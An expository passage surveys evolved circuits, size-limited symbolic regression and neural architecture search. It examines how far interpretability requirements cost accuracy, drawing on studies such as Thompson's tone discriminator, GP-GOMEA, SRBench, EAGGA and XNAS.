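By 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had worked out much of how the circuit works. They began by drawing it as a logic diagram, treating its cells as ordinary logic gates. The diagram contained feedback loops that the rules of digital design forbid unless a clock controls them, so it was unlikely to explain everything.

The diagram had three parts. When the input is high, it forces the gates in the first two parts to fixed values, much as a 0 on one input of an AND gate forces the output to 0. These parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the input falls. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady.

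The two researchers then applied single pulses. The output changed only after the input fell, reaching the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. That value depended on whether the input had been high for about 50 or 500 microseconds. This was astonishing because the circuit seemed completely inactive for almost the whole pulse, yet something had registered the pulse's length.

They looked for hidden activity in several ways:

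- The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They measured at least one signal in every feedback loop and saw no changes.
- They built a detector out of two cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside the chip, and it caught none.
- They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and it never worked.
- They rebuilt it from separate chips, and this copy didn't work either.

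They found a better clue in the evolutionary record, where they identified the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had the same logic diagram and differed only in details such as where a cell took an unused input from.

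In the final circuit, the first part begins to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the pulse's length affects how the oscillation starts. The other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. The researchers understood this conversion well and reproduced it in simulation. They could also explain the disconnected cells, which lie beside or on the paths of signals whose timing is critical.

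They never identified the physical effect that stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, self-heating and several other mechanisms. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even with this partial explanation, the researchers could judge it very unlikely that the circuit would work for a long time and then fail, because every high half of the input wave resets it to the same logic state. Predicting which other chips would run the circuit would probably require the missing part of the explanation, which concerns a property of the silicon.

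### Whether design rules make evolution harder

In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) proposed that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution can reach some of these, which may include better designs. They also suggested that the larger space open to evolution may contain circuits that are easier to improve in small steps.

They acknowledged that restricting a search to familiar designs makes the space smaller, includes some designs known to work, and lets engineers analyse the winning design with existing methods. But familiar designs usually come from a person who plans the whole and then divides it into parts, while evolution makes small changes and keeps the ones that help. If a controller stores a distance as an eight-bit binary number, changing one bit can turn 3 into 131, and the robot's behaviour may change completely.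 In an unclocked circuit, a slightly longer delay may change the behaviour only slightly, which lets evolution improve the circuit gradually.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands cited the biologist Günter Wagner, who argued that evolution needs a kind of modularity, so that a mutation affecting one function doesn't disrupt all the others. They accepted that modules might help evolution but thought the useful ones might look radically different from an engineer's. A module might be a part of the circuit's behaviour that physically involves the whole circuit.

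The three clocked runs with the robot are weak evidence for the evolvability argument, because the missing timers may explain the failures. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson and Husbands, evolved controllers on an array of 256 configurable transistors. They did more runs, ten for each version of the search. On an obstacle-avoidance task, all ten unrestricted runs succeeded, after an average of 617 generations. When they bypassed the transistors and left only the wiring, none of the ten runs succeeded within 12,000 generations. But wiring alone is a much less capable device, so these failures tell us little about the effect of rules meant to help people understand a design.

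They also evolved the settings of a simulated neural network with a layout they had chosen. All ten runs succeeded here too, but they took 1,806 generations on average, nearly three times as many as the other search. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the two searches encoded and mutated their candidates differently. Choosing a network's layout also doesn't make the trained network readable. If the difference is real, it is a difference in computing time, since every run met the standard for success.

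In a comparison more directly relevant to evolvability, Garvie and colleagues fixed the width of every transistor at a middle value and let the search vary only the lengths and connections. All ten runs still succeeded, but they took significantly longer than unrestricted runs. Fixing the lengths instead made no significant difference. The researchers think this is because the 16 available widths allow many small changes in behaviour, whereas the five lengths mostly produce large ones.

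The Sussex researchers favoured free evolution, but they had practical reasons to analyse the circuits it produced. Fitness tests have to be short because they take up most of the time in a search, so they can't reveal whether a circuit will behave normally for a long period and then suddenly change, as even a simple one can. Analysis may rule this out. Understanding how a circuit can fail also makes it easier to build a safe system around it, such as one that detects a fault and resets the circuit. And people can't learn a new design principle from a circuit unless they can work out some of what it does.

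### Circuits that depend on one device

An unrestricted search may produce circuits that rely on features of the particular hardware used to score them. Thompson and colleagues saw this when they evolved a simulated oscillator from 100 logic gates, each with a fixed delay drawn at random between one and five nanoseconds. The target was a 1 kHz square wave. After 40 generations, the best circuit produced spikes at about 4 kHz, roughly 4,500 times slower than the best circuit in the first population.

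It did this by combining trains of spikes with slightly different frequencies. Two trains with 1,000,000 and 1,004,000 spikes a second, for example, coincide about 4,000 times a second. The result depended on the exact delays. When the researchers drew new random delays from the same range, the circuit did no better than a randomly generated one.

The tone discriminator was less fragile. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

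Temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady instead.

Commercial chips made such effects hard to study. Layzell (1998) complained in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that researchers could not control a chip's architecture and could probe only a small part of it. He built a board on which software-controlled switches connect plug-in components. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator on this board from ten transistors, without the capacitors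 that normally set an oscillator's timing.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1% of the target. But when the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the software reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through the instrument.

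Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell had made the score depend partly on the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. Several circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. These signals were steady enough to score well during the brief test. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes this as cheating, and quotes Layzell's reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

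Bird and Layzell value the radio as an example of evolution constructing a sensor that nobody had specified. They accept that constraints would make such circuits more transparent, but say they would also prevent discoveries like this one. The radio was useless as an oscillator, though, and its high score was an artefact of the laboratory. A comparison between free and restricted searches that used such scores would overstate how much the restriction reduces performance. This error resembles the estimation error that arises with limited data, but here the limited sample is one chip in one room.

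### Robustness without readability

A clocked design usually works on any chip of the same model, because its behaviour doesn't depend on exact delays. Human design rules therefore make a circuit portable as well as easier to analyse. If evolution can produce portable circuits without these rules, the case for the rules depends more on whether they help people understand the circuits.

In 1996, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He continued to work on robustness in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Garvie and colleagues credit testing under several conditions with "some success".

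Their own experiments on the transistor array gave clearer results. They evolved obstacle-avoidance controllers on one half of the chip and then moved them to the other half. In all ten runs, the controller worked on the first half and failed on the second. In another ten runs, they chose a half at random for each test, and all ten controllers worked on both halves. In the runs they describe in detail, a suitable behaviour emerged after 300 generations with one half and 500 with both. They had only one chip, so they couldn't test whether the method also works across chips.

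Robustness can also arise without special tests and without anyone understanding the circuit. Thompson and colleagues changed each of the 32 memory bits in an evolved robot controller, one at a time, and found it quite tolerant of these faults. They could not say how much of the tolerance came from evolution and how much from the type of circuit. They then made one harmful fault permanent, and the population regained its earlier scores after ten more generations.

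### Replications on modern chips

Soon after Thompson's experiments, the manufacturer discontinued the chip series he had used. Chip makers also stopped publishing the configuration formats of later chips, which are needed to evolve a circuit bit by bit. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed the work after other researchers had reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

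They used 96 blocks of cells and no clock. Each block had 864 configuration bits, which made about 83,000 in all, far too many to search. They limited the connections between blocks and the functions each block could perform. They did this to make the search feasible, not to make the results readable.

A population of 50 circuits evolved into an oscillator that reached its target frequency within 100 generations, although the frequency later drifted by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration to 7°C, the chip had to warm up for several minutes before the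 circuit worked again.

For comparison, they designed a simple unclocked oscillator by hand and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Without a clock, even a fully understood circuit varied from chip to chip, but it worked on all four.

The dependence on one device therefore reappeared on modern hardware, at least for the one evolved circuit the researchers moved. In 2021 they were still working on repeating the tone discriminator experiment. All their circuits were unclocked, so they did not repeat the comparison between clocked and unclocked evolution. The evidence from that comparison is still limited to a handful of robot runs from 1995.

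## Evolving formulas that are both accurate and short

A computer can score a formula in a fraction of a second, but each robot controller had to run real motors for two minutes. Researchers can therefore tighten a restriction on formulas step by step and repeat each search dozens of times.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best values of a and b. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as NP-hard and note that many current methods are variants of genetic programming. Early versions drew a formula's constants at random, so a search could discard a good form because its constants were wrong. Many newer ones fit the constants to the data before scoring the formula.

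If a search rewards only accuracy, its formulas usually bloat, growing without matching gains in accuracy. For example, 3·x + 0·(y + z) gives the same results as 3·x. The extra part may even help the formula's descendants survive, because a mutation inside the brackets doesn't change the output. Some methods make bloat worse by stacking whole formulas on top of each other. Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions*, cite results with hundreds to billions of components.

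### Three ways to keep formulas short

Suppose a car's stopping distance is 40, 75, 120, 175, 240 and 315 feet at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 miles per hour. A search has found three formulas that estimate the distance from the speed v. The last three columns show each formula's average error plus a penalty of λ (lambda) for each symbol it contains, and the lowest total is best.

| Formula | Symbols | Average error (feet) | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 7 | Total, λ = 12 |
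|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4·v | 3 | 30.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 | **66.8** |
| v·v/15 | 5 | 10.3 | 20.3 | **45.3** | 70.3 |
| v + v·v/20 | 7 | 0 | **14.0** | 49.0 | 84.0 |

A hard size limit rejects every formula longer than a set length. With a limit of five symbols, the search returns v·v/15. The limit guarantees a short result, but someone has to choose it before knowing how much accuracy a few more symbols would add. In this case, two more symbols would eliminate the error.

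A penalty lets a formula grow if the extra symbols reduce the error enough. The exact formula scores best for any λ below about 5.1, v·v/15 scores best between 5.1 and 10.3, and 4·v scores best above that. These thresholds depend on the units of the error. With λ = 4, the exact formula scores best if the errors are in feet, but the shortest one does if they are in metres. Researchers often avoid this dependence by dividing the squared error by the variance of the data.

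Some useful formulas don't score best at any value of λ. Suppose the search had found 5·v − 80 instead of v·v/15. It also has five symbols, and its average error is 15.8 feet. It scores better than the exact formula only if λ is above 7.9, and better than 4·v only if λ is below 7.5, so no λ would select it. It is still useful, because its error is about half that of 4·v and it is shorter than the exact formula.

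Two-objective selection would keep 5·v − 80, because it is on the Pareto front. The usual algorithm, NSGA-II, sorts the candidates into layers. The top layer is the Pareto front, the next is the front of the remaining candidates, and so on. NSGA-II fills the next generation from the top layer down. If only part of a layer fits, the algorithm selects the candidates that differ most from their neighbours in error and size. At the end, the user chooses one formula from a range. *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Virgolin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed five years of research on multi-objective genetic programming and found NSGA-II in about 70% of the papers.

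### The price of a hard limit

Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues designed the search method GP-GOMEA specifically for small formulas. Each formula occupies a tree with a fixed number of positions, some of which may have no effect. In every generation, GP-GOMEA measures which groups of positions tend to vary together across the population. It then copies the contents of a group as a unit from one formula to another, and undoes the change if the error rises.

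They tested it on ten real-world data sets with 308 to 4,999 examples each, and allowed formulas of up to 15, 31 or 63 nodes. For nine of the data sets, the table gives the median test error over 30 runs as a percentage of the variance. Always predicting the average would score about 100. For comparison, the last column gives the error of decision trees with a depth of at most six.

| Data set | 15 nodes | 31 nodes | 63 nodes | Decision tree |
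|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 35.4 | 24.9 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Boston housing | 22.1 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| Concrete strength | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| Dow chemical | 24.3 | 18.7 | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| Energy for cooling | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Energy for heating | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tower | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| Red wine | 63.4 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| White wine | 70.2 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 72.2 |

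Lowering the limit from 63 nodes to 31 raised the error by about one percentage point on average across these nine data sets. Lowering it further to 15 added about three more points, over a third of which came from the airfoil data. The loss looks larger in relative terms. On the heating data, the error at 15 nodes was almost four times the error at 63, although both errors were small.

Virgolin and colleagues found the 15-node formulas mostly readable, some of the 31-node formulas hard to interpret, and the 63-node formulas too long to try to interpret. By their standard, keeping formulas readable therefore raised the error by one to four points, depending on how much effort a reader will accept. They judged readability themselves and didn't test it with readers. They also didn't run the search without a size limit, so the full increase in error could be larger.

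Their other comparisons show how much of the loss can come from the search method. Ordinary genetic programming with a limit of 15 nodes had an error of 3.9 on the heating data. The error rose to 7.6 when the researchers instead limited the height of the tree, which also allows up to 15 nodes, but only a perfectly balanced tree can reach that number. A third method, which normally builds large formulas, had an error of 20.5 on the Tower data with 15 nodes, against 13.0 for GP-GOMEA. Someone who tested a size limit only on that third method would conclude that short formulas are much less accurate than they can be.

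GP-GOMEA had a modest advantage over ordinary genetic programming with a node limit. It did significantly better in 87 comparisons and worse in 65, with 88 ties. Changing the kind of readable model sometimes helped more than allowing a longer formula. On the heating data, the decision tree beat the formulas at every size.

### SRBench and its newest edition

These errors date from 2019, and newer methods may do better at the same sizes. The main source of broader comparisons is SRBench, a public benchmark for symbolic regression. Its first edition, in 2021, compared 14 symbolic methods with seven standard machine-learning methods on 122 data sets without a known formula. It also tested whether the symbolic methods could recover known formulas from another 130 data sets.

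Accurate formulas were often very long. Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More* that several methods produced formulas averaging more than 100 components, which they consider too large to interpret. GP-GOMEA achieved some of the best combinations of accuracy and size.

However, *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that the sizes in that edition were not comparable, because each method could report its own measure of complexity. The paper instead counts the nodes that remain after simplification. The choice of data was also uneven, since 62 of the 122 data sets came from one family of synthetic problems, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025).

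Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues' 2025 edition covers 25 methods, with 30 runs on each of 24 data sets. They dropped problems on which linear regression alone, or every method tested earlier, had explained more than 99% of the variance. They grouped the remaining problems by size and difficulty and picked 12 to represent the groups. The other 12 come from science, including Kepler's data on planetary orbits, which has only six data points. They found no single algorithm that was best on all the data sets.

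It is hard to tell from the benchmark how much accuracy is generally lost by keeping formulas short. The methods differ in much more than formula length, so comparing a method that produces short formulas with one that produces long formulas doesn't isolate the effect of length. Aldeia and colleagues also chose each method's settings by accuracy alone, so a method might have found shorter formulas with different settings. Many of the scientific data sets come from laws that people already know how to write briefly. Short formulas should do well on these data sets but may do worse on problems that have no simple law.

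### When short formulas fill the population

Selecting for both accuracy and shortness can distort measurements of the trade-off between them. No formula is shorter than one symbol, so the most accurate one-symbol formula is always on the Pareto front. Every copy of it is too, and NSGA-II gives copies the same high priority as the original. Short formulas are easy to find and copy, so they multiply before the search has found accurate longer ones.

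Liu, Virgolin and colleagues observed this on the airfoil data with a population of 500. One-symbol formulas always made up more than 30% of the population, and the search rarely found formulas with more than 20 symbols.

The copies would do little harm if they were good starting points for longer formulas. To test this, the researchers ran searches for accuracy alone with different size limits to get good formulas of many sizes. They then changed these formulas at random and counted how often the offspring were among the most accurate 10%. Larger formulas produced such offspring more often. In crossover, the formula that received a new part had to be fairly large, but the one that donated the part could be any size. The researchers call the problem evolvability degeneration, because formulas that are unlikely to lead to better ones take over the population.

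Their correction, evoNSGA-II, gives each formula size a quota based on its recent success. For each size of parent, it measures the share of offspring that are more accurate than the current population's median. Suppose there are only three sizes, and this share is 5% for one-symbol parents, 15% for five-symbol parents and 30% for 15-symbol parents. In a population of 1,000, the quotas would be 100, 300 and 600. The algorithm still works down through the layers, but it skips a formula if its size has used up its quota. If places remain, it starts again from the top.

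Liu and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, a single number that is higher when error is low at every formula size, with a maximum of 1.21 in their set-up. On the airfoil test data, the correction raised hypervolume from 0.71 to 0.81. This gain is roughly equivalent to lowering the best available error by a tenth of the variance, averaged over all size limits up to about 100 symbols. Across ten data sets, evoNSGA-II was significantly better than NSGA-II on nine and no different on the tenth.

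Moving duplicates to the bottom of the ranking is simpler than using quotas and worked nearly as well. It reached a hypervolume of 0.80 on the airfoil data, and the quotas beat it on only two of the ten test sets and lost on one. Another approach gradually shifts weight from size to accuracy during the run. With a fixed schedule it reached 0.78, but a version that adjusted the weight to the state of the population reached only 0.67, below plain NSGA-II.

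This problem can make shortness seem to reduce accuracy more or less than it does. Someone who compares NSGA-II's most accurate formula with the result of a search for accuracy alone may wrongly blame the preference for short formulas when NSGA-II did worse because copies crowded out its better candidates. But someone who looks only at NSGA-II's trade-off curve might see little gain from longer formulas, because the search never found the good ones.

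The correction also helped least with the shorter, more readable formulas. On the airfoil data, only evoNSGA-II reliably found accurate formulas with more than about 30 symbols, a length already near the limit of what the GP-GOMEA researchers could interpret. Between about 10 and 20 symbols, NSGA-II and the method that demotes duplicates sometimes found better formulas, because more of their search was in that range.

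### Why length is a poor measure of readability

All these experiments treat a shorter formula as a more interpretable one. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* offers a partial check. It drew 334 responses, each with eight questions about randomly generated formulas. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

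score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation directly inside another

Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. The formula sin(√x) has three symbols and two non-arithmetic operations, one nested inside the other, so it scores 66.2. A formula with 29 symbols that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division scores 66.3. Under the model, the two are about equally easy to understand, although the second is almost ten times as long.

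That seems doubtful, and the evidence for the model is thin. The researchers had 73 data points after merging similar questions, and the model explained only about half of the variation in them. The model also assumes that the thirtieth symbol adds no more difficulty than the third. Most respondents probably came from universities or online mathematics forums, where the researchers advertised the survey, and they answered questions about abstract variables. An engineer reading a formula about concrete may find different things difficult. The survey gives stronger evidence that the type of operation matters than that length matters little.

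The researchers then used the model's score instead of length as the second objective in NSGA-II. They ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 data sets and compared formulas near the accurate end of each front. The version using the model's score had a significantly lower test error on nine data sets. Its formulas were often longer but contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. On the Dow chemical data, for example, its typical formula had nine symbols and a training error of 34% of the variance, while the typical formula from the version that minimised length had three symbols and an error of 45%.

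Those three-symbol formulas are far shorter than readability requires, even though the search allowed up to 100 symbols. On the Tower data, the length-minimising search had a test error of about 38% near the accurate end of its front, while GP-GOMEA reached 13% with no more than 15 nodes. The two studies used different operations, data splits and computing time, but the large difference suggests that the length-minimising search was failing for reasons other than a real conflict between accuracy and readability.

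Evolvability degeneration is a likely reason, because this was the same combination of NSGA-II and length. The learned score may therefore have helped partly by keeping the population varied. The researchers similarly suggest that, because their score depends on several features of a formula, more formulas can coexist without one beating another on both objectives. If so, a better measure of interpretability would improve accuracy for a reason that has little to do with people's understanding. The researchers later tried learning such scores from individual users during a run.

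### Trade-offs in models of tabular data

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, replaced length with three measures: the share of input features a model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect can change direction. In a loan model without such changes, for example, a higher income could never lower an applicant's score.

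They applied these measures to XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Their search, EAGGA, sorts the features into groups. The model ignores one group, and features in the other groups may interact only with features in their own group. The search also decides whether the effects of each group's features may change direction. XGBoost then trains a model under these rules.

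The researchers compared the results with four other kinds of model on 20 yes-or-no classification tasks, with ten runs per task. These included ordinary XGBoost, tuned for accuracy, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. Every method had eight hours on one processor. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on accuracy and all three interpretability measures, and better on at least one of them.

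| Competing model | Share of runs in which an EAGGA model dominated it |
|---|---|
| Random forest (untuned) | 81% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 46% |
| XGBoost | 40% |
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 30% |

In 40% of runs, at least one constrained model matched or beat ordinary XGBoost on accuracy without being more complex on any of the three measures. In the other 60%, ordinary XGBoost kept some advantage, most likely in accuracy, but the percentages don't show how large it was. Schneider and colleagues report that the most accurate EAGGA models performed similarly to tuned XGBoost and used fewer features, interactions and effects that change direction.

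The comparison favored EAGGA in several ways. EAGGA produced a whole set of models in each run, while each competitor submitted one, so it had more chances to do well on the test data by luck. A person can inspect each of the Explainable Boosting Machine's curves, but it got the worst possible score on two of the three measures because it always uses every feature and can't guarantee the direction of an effect. In some runs, it was also so slow that the researchers had to use its default settings.

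EAGGA's models may still be hard to follow. A model that uses five features without interactions can contain hundreds of trees. The researchers accept that people may not be able to interpret a model directly even if it scores well on their measures, but they argue that such a model is much easier to summarise afterwards. Their results therefore support the narrower claim that a search can often remove features and interactions from a model with little loss of accuracy.

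How they built the constraints into the search also mattered. They compared EAGGA with a standard multi-objective search that measured the same properties but could change only XGBoost's ordinary settings. That search could reward simple models but had no direct way to construct them. EAGGA usually found an equal or better set of trade-offs, and lost only on tasks with few features.

### What a trade-off curve can show

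Each point on a trade-off curve shows the size and measured accuracy of a design that a search has found, but a better design of the same size may exist. On the airfoil data with a limit of 15 nodes, for example, GP-GOMEA's typical error was 35.4%, while ordinary genetic programming reached 32.8% in the same study.

More searching can only lower the best error found at each size on a given set of data. The measured loss of accuracy from shortness can still rise or fall, because finding a better long formula increases it and finding a better short one reduces it. The difference in error between the two ends of a curve is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the optimum gap. If the lowest possible error is known, subtracting it from the error at the short end gives an upper limit. In the stopping-distance example, the lowest possible error is zero, so the best five-symbol formula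 can be at most 10.3 feet worse than that. A flat curve also shows that the Rashomon set around the best formula found so far includes a short one.

Exhaustive search can find the most accurate formula when formulas are very short. With four arithmetic operations and ten possible variables or constants, there are only 32,000 ways to write a formula with five symbols, and a computer can check them all. There are about 700 trillion with 15 symbols and about 10³² with 31. Many of these are different ways of writing the same formula, but even after removing duplicates, a full search is infeasible at the upper end of the readable range. At those sizes, researchers have to use the best formulas found so far to estimate how much accuracy is lost by keeping formulas short.

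## Neural networks searched or trained under an interpretability requirement

A short formula uses notation that people know, but a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights that nobody chooses individually. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, while neural architecture search selects only the layers and connections. An interpretability constraint can therefore apply to the architecture, the weights or both.

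### What a readable architecture leaves open

Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, it outputs 1 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. A diagram of the connections looks the same in all three cases.

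In a large network, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that people design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge from it. A constraint on the architecture alone therefore can't guarantee that anyone will understand the trained network. It could still help if training tends to produce weights that are easier to interpret in some arrangements of layers than in others.

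### Evolving networks for accuracy and "introspectability"

Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, tested this idea on image classifiers with a search called XNAS. Every network in their design space has the same overall skeleton, which stacks copies of one small cell. The cell has six possible connections, and the search picks one of five options for each:

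- a larger or a smaller convolution, which applies the same trained filter at every position in the image
- average pooling, which averages neighbouring positions and has no weights
- a direct copy
- no connection

This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to specify a cell, of which 6,466 are really different.

XNAS measures interpretability by a score called introspectability, which is higher when a network responds differently to different classes of image. To compute it, the program runs held-out images through the trained network, records the outputs of all layers as one list of numbers per image, and averages the lists within each class. The score is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between these class averages, taken over all pairs of classes.

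Suppose a network has two neurons, and their average outputs are (3, 0) for cats, (0, 2) for ships and (3, 3) for trucks. The distance is 1 between cats and ships and about 0.29 for each of the other two pairs, so introspectability is about 0.53. If all three classes produced the same pattern, introspectability would be 0.

The search starts with 64 random cells. It trains a network from each, measures the network's accuracy and introspectability, and uses NSGA-II to select parents for crossover and mutation. Carmichael and colleagues ran it for 18 generations on MNIST (handwritten digits), 34 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 11 on ImageNet-16-120 (photographs in 120 classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels). For comparison, they ran searches that selected only for accuracy.

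Their results include the hypervolume, which here is the area under the Pareto front above the accuracy of random guessing. The last column of the table gives the hypervolume divided by the highest introspectability reached, plus the accuracy of random guessing. This equals the accuracy of the best design that meets a required level of introspectability, averaged over all levels from zero to the highest reached, and it measures the constraint's average effect on accuracy.

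| Data set | Best accuracy, selecting for accuracy only | Best accuracy, selecting for both | Average best accuracy over all required levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | about 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 87.9% | about 63% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 47.8% | 47.3% | about 36% |

Selecting for both objectives hardly changed the best accuracy, but the most accurate network on the front may have very little introspectability. The last column is more informative because it shows how much accuracy a user would lose by requiring the highest introspectability that the search reached. The loss was almost zero on digits but averaged about 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

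Most of that loss was probably at the upper end of the introspectability range. The accuracy-only search happened to find networks with introspectability up to 0.33, and the same calculation gives an average best accuracy of about 82% up to that level. The search for both objectives reached 0.55. If it did at least as well as the accuracy-only search up to 0.33, its best accuracy between 0.33 and 0.55 averaged at most about 35%, where random guessing would score 10%. So a moderate introspectability requirement may have lowered accuracy by about five points, while a strict one left the classifier too inaccurate to be of much use.

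Even the five-point figure may overstate how much accuracy is lost to interpretability itself. Carmichael and colleagues found that the more introspectable networks had more pooling, fewer convolutions and fewer weights, so part of the loss may be due to their smaller capacity. Comparing networks with equal numbers of weights would help separate the two effects.

Carmichael and colleagues also took the most accurate architecture XNAS found for CIFAR-10, quadrupled its number of filters and trained it fully, which reduced its error to 4.45%. Three earlier searches, which had balanced accuracy against computation or power consumption, had reached errors between 3.85% and 4.36%. This shows that XNAS can find a good classifier, but they chose the network for its accuracy, so we can learn little from the result about how much performance is lost when introspectability is high.

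### Whether introspectability measures understanding

Introspectability doesn't depend on whether anyone can name what a neuron detects. A network that processed cats and ships with two completely separate sets of incomprehensible neurons would score 1 for that pair of classes. Carmichael and colleagues concede that someone with access to a model can cheat by adding useless blocks after the output layer. They describe the score as suited to technical users but didn't test it with any.

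Introspectability did prove useful for finding errors. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were given wrong labels, a highly introspectable network was better at identifying them than one with a low score. The distances between classes also predicted which classes a network would confuse, with a correlation of 0.85 for the highly introspectable networks and 0.59 for the others. In one case, training a network further to push apart the patterns of two classes it often confused reduced the confusion a little without a significant loss of accuracy.

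These benefits help someone maintaining a classifier, but they do not amount to interpretability as defined here, since a person who knows that a network confuses cats with dogs may still be unable to predict its answer for a particular cat.

For the 120-class task, the researchers used a different version of the score, which multiplies the distance between two classes by their similarity in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Two classes one link apart get a weight of 1/2, and two classes nine links apart get 1/10. The stated aim was to penalise networks that respond similarly to dissimilar things, but the published formula gives the most weight to separating similar things, so the score may not reward what the researchers intended.

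Carmichael and colleagues say their results seem to contradict Rudin's view that there need not be a trade-off between interpretability and performance. They add that the two may not conflict, because they compared networks from one design space, while Rudin compares different kinds of model. A small decision tree might match a network on some problem even if every introspectable network in that design space does badly.

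### Classifying images by resemblance

Another approach is to fix the form of the explanation, then search for the network that works best with it. *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (Li and King, 2023) does this with prototypes, which are small patches from the training images. Its classifier, NASXNet, compares patches of a new image with the prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a class. A person can see, for instance, that it chose a species of sparrow because the wing resembled a particular wing in the training data.

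Earlier classifiers of this kind attached prototypes to a standard network that people had designed for another purpose. Li and King suspected that such networks extract the wrong features for comparing patches, so they searched for a suitable cell on CIFAR-10 and reused it on three other data sets. Their search method adjusts the architecture by gradient descent rather than by evolution. The table gives the accuracies of their network and of EfficientNet-B6, a strong network designed without explanations in mind.

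| Data set | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B6 with prototypes | NASXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 87.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Bird species | 83.3% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Car models | 93.1% | 89.0% | 91.2% |

Li and King claim that NASXNet performs "on par with non-explainable models". This is true against ResNet-101, an older network, which NASXNet beat on all four data sets. NASXNet scored one or two points lower than EfficientNet-B6 on three data sets and twelve points lower on CIFAR-100. Adding prototypes to EfficientNet-B6 reduced its accuracy. The search recovered more than half of that loss on three data sets, but almost none on CIFAR-100.

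Requiring a network to use prototypes can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the network. Adding them to VGG-19, an older and weaker network, raised its accuracy in classifying birds from 75.1% to 78.0%.

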